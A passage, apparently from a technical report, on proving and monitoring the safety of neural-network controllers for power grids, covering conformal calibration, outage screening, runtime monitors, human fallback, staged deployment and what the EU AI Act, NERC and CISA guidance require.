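The model's past errors come from conditions that the old controller created. A new controller may drive the grid into conditions where the model is less accurate, and past and future cases are then no longer exchangeable. An optimisation program makes this worse. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) points out that a program searching for the best decision according to a learned model can choose one that the model wrongly shows as permitted. The paper's method therefore has engineers check a sample of the decisions the program returns before deployment, and calibrates on that sample.

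Operators can first check a new voltage controller in a simulator. Suppose the simulator underestimated the peak voltage by at most 0.004 pu in 99 runs with the old controller, and it predicts a peak of 1.044 pu with the new one. With the old error margin of 0.004 pu, the peak could reach 1.048 pu, which is below the limit of 1.05 pu, so the new controller would pass. But if the new controller can increase the simulator's error in any run by up to 0.003 pu, the margin has to grow to 0.007 pu. The peak could then reach 1.051 pu, so the controller fails.

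*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder case, in which the controller uses the band as its safety margin. A wider band changes the controller's actions, which in turn change the errors engineers use to calculate the band. The paper gives an example in which every calibration run is safe, but a controller built with the resulting band can leave the safe set.

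Their solution is to calculate how much the error in any run can grow when the controller changes, and to add this to the band. The new band r then appears on both sides of the equation. In a simple version, let r₀ be the band in the present controller, q the band from new runs with that controller, and L the most that the error can grow per unit of change in the band:

r = q + L·|r − r₀|

With r₀ = 0.004, q = 0.005 and L = 0.5, the solution is r = 0.006 pu. If L is 1 or more, no band satisfies the equation for the same r₀ and q, so engineers cannot prove the new controller safe this way.

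Engineers can also allow for the overall difference between the simulator and the grid. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes bands that remain valid if the simulator's and the grid's distributions of outcomes differ by at most ε. This difference can be measured as the largest gap in the probability of any event. If engineers then calibrate the bands for a miss rate of α in the simulator, the miss rate on the real grid is at most α + ε. To keep the total to 1% when ε is 0.5%, they have to calibrate for 0.5%, which takes at least 199 past cases. If ε is 1% or more, no finite band can guarantee a 1% miss rate.

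The value of ε must be assumed or estimated, and simulation alone cannot measure how much the simulator differs from the real grid. Another approach gives more weight to past cases that would be more likely under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when cases have many variables, as grid cases do. Its method uses data from a controller known to be safe to limit how far a new controller may depart from the safe one. An operator could apply the same principle by introducing a new controller in small steps and taking new measurements after each step.

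### Checking a random sample of present cases

*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) presents a method that uses no past data to check whether a proposed dispatch would overload any line after any single outage. Running a full AC power flow for every outage takes too long, so operators usually skip those that a quick linear estimate shows to be harmless. Manoharan's method runs the full calculation on a random sample of the outages for the present dispatch, then skips only the outages whose estimates are below a threshold that the sample supports.

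In the simplest case, 15 sampled outages without an overload are enough to show with 90% confidence that the overload rate is no higher than the permitted 15%. If the rate were 15%, the chance of seeing no overloads in 15 outages would be 0.85¹⁵, or 8.7%, which is below 10%. The rule of three uses the same reasoning. The result remains valid even if the estimate is poor, but the program then has to run more full calculations.

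The next table shows results for a 1,354-bus grid under stress. The paper attributes the stress to a new controller, but its description of the experiments indicates that Manoharan stressed the grid by scaling the loads.

| Method | Skipped outages that overload a line | Outages checked in full |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | 33.5% | 1% |
| Linear estimate with a 10% margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Threshold calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
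| Random sample of present outages | 1.1% | 47% |

The 10% margin did not help because the linear estimate was badly wrong. Under stress, it predicted no overload for 97% of the outages that caused one.

In another test, on a 300-bus grid, Manoharan did change the controller, though neither the old one nor the new one was a neural network. The old controller spread generation proportionally, while the new one minimised cost without considering outages. The change raised the share of outages that would overload a line from 30% to 61%. The threshold calibrated on the old controller let through 16.6%, slightly above the permitted 15%. The sampling method let through 4.3% but had to check 84% of the outages in full.

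A permitted rate of 15% is far looser than the usual standard, which requires the grid to survive any single outage. On the 1,354-bus grid, the method skipped about 930 outages. The guarantee would have held even if roughly 170 of them had overloaded a line, but about 10 did. The guarantee also does not cover voltage limits. Operators can always check the most dangerous outages in full and use sampling for the rest.

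### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors for neural networks are out-of-distribution detectors, which raise an alarm when an input looks different from the training data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should instead reject wrong outputs, and that a detector can give a false impression of safety even if it recognises unusual inputs very well.

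In the two-bus grid, the original network overloads the line by 8 MW at a demand of 120 MW, which is inside its domain. At 50 MW, which is outside the domain, its output is correct. A perfect detector of out-of-domain demand would therefore accept the harmful output and reject the correct one.

Such a detector usually has no certificate because no theorem connects its score to the size of the network's error. The domain check also uses only the input, but a separate proof covers every input that passes. Engineers could use distance from the training data in the same way if they also had a proven limit on how quickly the error grows with that distance.

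Some detectors check the activity of neurons inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes one that records which neurons are on for each training input and raises an alarm when a new input's pattern differs too much from the recorded ones. On a network that recognises traffic signs, the monitor raised an alarm for 4.58% of ordinary inputs, and the network was wrong in 54.54% of those cases. At 288 dispatches a day, the same rates would mean about 13 alarms, six of them false. The two rates do not show how many errors the monitor missed.

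Conformal methods can limit a detector's false alarms. A program compares the new input's score with the scores of past inputs and raises an alarm only if the new score is among the highest, for example the top 1%. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses this approach because a monitor that runs constantly must not raise too many false alarms. The 1% limit on false alarms holds only while conditions are unchanged, and the method does not limit missed alarms.

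### False alarms and missed alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose one dispatch in 1,000 would break a limit, and a monitor catches 95% of these while wrongly rejecting 1% of the good ones. In a year of 105,120 dispatches, the monitor catches about 100 bad dispatches, misses about five and raises about 1,050 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 11 is real.

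Whether this is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. If it starts a conventional solver, three extra runs a day take very little computing time, and engineers can make the monitor more sensitive to reduce the five misses. If each alarm needs a person's attention, operators may start to ignore them. For a controller that acts within seconds, a false alarm switches control to the baseline controller, which is safe but performs worse.

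### When the monitor fails together with the controller

A monitor that uses the same measurements as the neural controller can fail at the same time. In the two-bus network with the 10 MW safety margin, if the demand meter sticks at 80 MW while real demand rises to 135 MW, the domain check still passes. The neural controller keeps the cheap generator at 72 MW, so the slack generator would have to supply 63 MW, 3 MW more than it can.

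A separate meter on the slack generator would expose the fault, because its reading of 60 MW plus the 72 MW is far more than 80 MW. But an attacker who made that meter show 8 MW would keep all the figures consistent. A test based on the grid's equations cannot detect false readings that satisfy those equations. Operators would have to rely on a signal from outside this set of meters, such as the falling frequency.

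If noise and faults are limited in size, engineers can calculate a range that must contain the true state of the system. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) does this with an interval observer, which updates a lower and an upper bound as new measurements arrive. If the bounds allow voltage readings between 1.018 and 1.024 pu, a reading of 1.030 pu proves that something is wrong, but a faulty reading of 1.023 pu passes even if the true voltage is 1.019 pu. The proof holds only if noise and disturbances stay within the assumed limits. The researchers demonstrated the method on a simulated car, not a grid.

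A shared model causes the same problem as shared measurements. If both the network's training data and the monitor use DC-OPF, neither accounts for voltage, and the monitor will accept a dispatch that causes overvoltage. The monitor therefore needs some measurements and equations that the neural controller does not use. The monitor can also crash or respond too late, so a safe design requires its approval for every controller output and starts the fallback if approval does not arrive in time.

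## What do regulators and grid operators require?

Most of the measures above come from research, and few have run on a real grid. There appears to be no documented case of a transmission operator letting a neural network dispatch generators or switch lines without approval from a person or a conventional program. Operators don't have to publish such details, so undocumented systems may exist. The rules and guidance that apply to neural controllers mainly call for testing, human oversight and a fallback, and none requires a proof of how the controller behaves in the worst case.

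### What learned systems do in control rooms

A learned system can advise, propose or act. A demand forecast is advice, because people still have to decide how to respond. A recommended generator setting is a proposal if someone has to approve it. The system acts only if its output takes effect without approval.

Grid operators' own documents describe AI as a source of advice and proposals. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as decision support that gives control-room staff insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, is cautious about the pace of adoption. In *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it lists five needs that an operator must meet to deploy AI and keep it running, and it expects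 the benefits to take time.

CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, ran a working group on machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024. The group presents machine learning largely as a way to help operators cope with too much data and a growing mental workload.

RTE, the French transmission operator, has run public competitions in which learned controllers operate a simulated grid. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET develops AI to work with the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic, and AI-EFFECT builds facilities for testing AI in the energy sector. Both are research and testing projects, so they do not show that grid operators use AI routinely.

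Learned models may have more freedom inside single devices. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, lists established and potential uses of AI in industry, including local controllers that run small pre-trained models to balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. The list covers all critical infrastructure and doesn't show how many such devices are on power grids.

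Grids already rely on automatic control. Protective relays disconnect lines within a fraction of a second, and automatic generation control adjusts power stations every few seconds. Engineers accept these systems because they follow simple rules whose output is easy to predict. But nobody can tell from a neural controller's weights how it will respond to an untested input.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's *Recital 55*, reproduced by DATUREX, explains that such AI is classed as high-risk because a failure could endanger lives and health on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life.

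It is unclear whether this category includes an optimization proxy. The 2024 text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A learned runtime monitor fits this description, but a neural network that sets the dispatch fits it poorly because a grid cannot run without a dispatch. However, the Act's general definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a bad dispatch could endanger both.

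Article 9 is one of the three articles that matter most if a neural controller is high-risk. It requires a risk management process that covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, which includes a grid operator that trains a network for its own control room.

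Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. A person cannot review each action of a controller that acts every few milliseconds, but can still stop it. Stopping it is safe only if something else, such as a baseline controller, takes over.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness but does not require them.

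None of these articles requires a proof of the worst case, and random tests can meet a probabilistic threshold. If the threshold were a violation rate below 0.1%, 5,000 random samples without a violation would be enough, however large the violations that the tests missed might be. Since engineers can now calculate the worst case, a regulator could argue that it is reasonably foreseeable. By that argument, a provider that had run only random tests would have an incomplete risk assessment.

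The duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU product safety law, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

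A grace period exempts systems in use before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Engineers often retrain a neural controller when the grid changes, so its provider would have to decide whether new weights count as a significant design change.

### North American reliability standards

NERC's mandatory standards apply to the state of the grid and the people who run it, whether a neural network or a conventional solver calculated the settings. Operators must make regular real-time assessments and respond to any exceeded limit, such as an overload, and people in real-time operating positions must be NERC-certified. The standards don't require an operator to prove how a neural network behaves in the worst case.

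New rules related to AI will address its demand for electricity rather than its use in the control room. In July 2026, FERC directed NERC to write standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, an industry initiative led by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). Its more than 25 founding members include NERC, PJM and MISO. The initiative plans to produce a framework of failure modes, autonomy levels and guardrails, templates for documenting a system's risks, and an open-source assessment toolkit. Its assessments will be tiered, so a controller that acts alone could face stricter demands than a forecasting tool. The templates could include a verified bound on a controller's worst-case behavior, but the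 published plan does not require one before a controller is used.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

The guidance CISA published in December 2025 is the most detailed of these documents on how to operate an AI system. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, and it is voluntary. It covers operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

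CISA and its partners advise companies to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. If they choose AI, they should limit its active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They should also set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails. The advice is stricter for large language models, which can invent plausible but false answers and should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

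Companies should first test the AI on equipment built for testing, then on realistic systems outside live operation, including real hardware connected to a simulation. They should test it on the live system only after completing those stages.

The guidance comes close to asking for the worst case when it recommends that operators understand the states in which an AI system can fail to give accurate and reliable results. A worst-case calculation directly addresses this by finding the demand pattern at which a network does the most harm. However, a company could also follow the recommendation by listing failures found in tests, and the guidance does not ask for proof that the list is complete.

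The agencies also acknowledge that technical standards for AI are written mostly for office and internet systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### Introducing a neural controller in stages

An operator can give a neural controller more influence step by step and gather different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Influence on the grid | What it can show | What it cannot show |
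|---|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | None, uses stored records | Errors under past conditions | Errors under conditions missing from the records |
| Parallel running | None, uses live data | Whether the data, software and timing work in practice | How the grid would respond to the network's actions |
| Advice | A person decides | Whether operators understand and use the proposals | How the network would perform without them |
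| Limited authority | Acts within a narrow band | How the grid responds to small actions | The effect of larger actions |
| Full authority | Acts over its whole range | Performance in the conditions met so far | Performance in conditions that have not yet occurred |

Offline replay is fast. Ten years of five-minute dispatches is about 1.05 million cases, which a network that needs a millisecond per case would finish in under 20 minutes. Engineers can also replay the worst inputs that a verifier found and artificial cases that the records lack.

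Parallel running works better for an optimization proxy than for a feedback controller. A proxy's dispatch depends on demand, so engineers can calculate the line flows it would have caused. A feedback controller's actions normally change its next measurement, but during parallel running its measurements reflect another controller's actions instead.

Parallel running would not reveal the instability of the voltage controller in the earlier example, which corrects too strongly. When the voltage is 0.02 pu too high, the neural controller outputs a command to remove 0.1 pu of reactive power, but the command is not carried out. The existing controller brings the voltage back smoothly, so the neural controller's commands shrink along with the error. Every logged command has the right sign, and nothing looks unstable. The growing oscillation would start only after the neural controller took over.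 Engineers therefore need a stability proof, or at least a simulation in which the controller's actions affect the simulated grid, before they give it any control.

When a neural network advises operators, their choices affect the evidence about how well it works. If they reject a proposal, no one can observe its effect on the grid. An acceptance rate of 99% may mean that the proposals are good or that operators have stopped checking them.

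Limiting a neural network's authority can provide a guarantee that holds whatever the network's weights are. In the two-bus grid at a demand of 120 MW, suppose a conventional solver sets the cheap generator to 78 MW and the neural network may move it by up to 2 MW either way. The line then carries at most 80 MW. The guarantee adds up to $120 an hour to the cost of the optimal dispatch.

Even when each generator is kept within a narrow band, the changes can add up on a large grid. On the 300-bus grid, the network sets 56 generators. If each may move by 2 MW, the flow on one line could in theory change by up to 112 MW. Engineers have to calculate the combined effect on each line before they choose the bands.

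### Why clean parallel running would take 30 years

Suppose a regulator wants to know with 95% confidence that a neural controller would cause fewer than one violation in ten years. By the rule of three, T years without a violation show that the rate is below about 3/T a year. To bring this down to one in ten years, engineers need

3/T = 1/10, so T = 30 years

Thirty years at one dispatch every five minutes is about 3.15 million dispatches in a row without a violation. Violations tend to come in runs, so it makes sense to count each run as one event, but the requirement is still 30 years. A single violation during that time would raise it to about 47 years. One year without a violation shows only that the rate is probably below three a year.

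No operator could complete such a test in practice. Over 30 years, power stations close, new lines open and demand changes, so results from the early years would be weak evidence about the grid at the end. Engineers would also have to restart the count each time they retrained the network. Running ten networks on ten grids for three years would not solve the problem either, because each network has its own weights and worst inputs.

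Simulation can supply 3.15 million cases in a day, but the result then describes the simulated conditions. It applies to the real grid only if rare combinations of weather, demand and outages occur as often in the simulation as in reality, and nobody can confirm that without many years of records.

Parallel running is more useful for events that happen often. If demand leaves the declared domain in 1% of dispatches, the domain check fails about three times a day. A few months of parallel running are then enough to estimate how often the fallback solver will run. A worst-case proof can cover the rare violations inside the domain, which parallel running would take decades to rule out.

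### Can a person act as the fallback?

To correct a neural controller, an operator needs time to notice the problem, understand it and choose a response, and the equipment needs time to carry it out. The time available varies widely.

| Problem | Time available | Can an operator correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of 800 to 900 MVA on NERC's example line | Four hours | Usually |
| Flow of 900 to 950 MVA on the same line | 15 minutes | Only if generators can move fast enough |
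| Flow above 950 MVA on the same line | None | No |
| Sequence of large overvoltage trips, as in the Iberian blackout | 24 seconds until the AC lines to France and Morocco had disconnected | No |
| Voltage rise under the badly trained controller in the earlier example | Less than 0.3 seconds | No |

A human operator can serve as a fallback when a line is allowed to stay overloaded for 15 minutes. Suppose the operator takes five minutes to notice the overload and decide what to do, and the generator that relieves the line can change its output by 2 MW a minute. The generator can then remove 20 MW of overload in the remaining ten minutes. The 8 MW overload in the two-bus grid would be gone nine minutes after it began, but a 50 MW overload would take 30 minutes, which exceeds the limit.

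The operator can therefore serve as the fallback only if something else keeps the overload below about 20 MW. A verified bound on the network or a limit on how much it may change each generator's output could do this. Without either, an error could be too large for the operator to correct.

People cannot respond quickly enough to fast voltage and stability problems, even with more training or staff. The same difficulty already exists on the demand side of the grid, where Patel reports NERC's warning that disturbances from large computing loads can develop within seconds, leaving little or no time to respond. A fast neural controller therefore needs an automatic baseline controller, and the operator's job is to decide whether to switch the neural controller on.

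Even with enough time, staff may be unable to step in. CISA and its partners warn that people who depend on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and that false alarms distract staff and lead to further mistakes. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors. For most dispatches, the practical way for an operator to step in is to start a conventional solver or carry out a precomputed action.

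Requiring an operator to approve every dispatch doesn't solve this, because it would mean 288 approvals a day, each covering many generators. An operator who sees no mistakes for months is likely to start approving out of habit. A program is better at comparing every line flow with its limit, and it can call the operator only when a check fails.

### Proof or acceptable risk?

Some researchers argue that critical infrastructure needs mathematical guarantees, because neither tests nor parallel running can rule out rare, large violations. Venzke and colleagues see the lack of such guarantees as a major barrier to adoption.

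Others consider a small, monitored risk acceptable. They argue that protective relays, reserves and operators already deal with failed power stations and lightning strikes, so they can also deal with an occasional bad dispatch. Klamkin and colleagues object that worst-case results are too pessimistic. The AI Act accepts some remaining risk, and CISA and its partners state that no company can reduce risk to zero.

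Requiring complete guarantees from neural network controllers would hold them to a stricter standard than conventional systems. AC-OPF solvers sometimes fail, and operators usually plan for the loss of any single piece of equipment, not every combination of losses. A guarantee can also miss the relevant risk. For example, a DC-OPF proof would not cover an overvoltage event like the Iberian blackout. On some large grids, the verifier runs out of time with only wide bounds on the worst case.

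Relying on existing defences also has weaknesses. Relays can make a blackout worse, as they did in Spain, and a reserve that covers the neural network's errors is not fully available when a power station fails. The defences may also fail at the same time as the neural network. If the network causes one violation a year and operators fail to correct one in ten, there will be one uncorrected violation every ten years on average. But if most violations happen during heatwaves or storms, when operators are already busy and fail to correct half of them, there will be closer to one every two years.

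Existing defences have limited capacity. A 15 MW reserve can absorb an error of up to 15 MW, and an operator who can remove 20 MW in time can correct an overload of up to 20 MW. Even engineers who accept some risk must therefore prove that the error will stay within these limits, which random tests cannot do.

Engineers can limit the action that reaches the grid without having to bound the neural network itself. They can use a narrow band, a check against every line limit or a proven baseline controller. A regulator could ask for proof that this limit holds, and use tests and parallel running to establish how often the fallback takes over and what it costs. This would allow networks that are too large to verify. The proof would still assume that the grid model, the measurements and the fallback are reliable, so operators would need to test those regularly.
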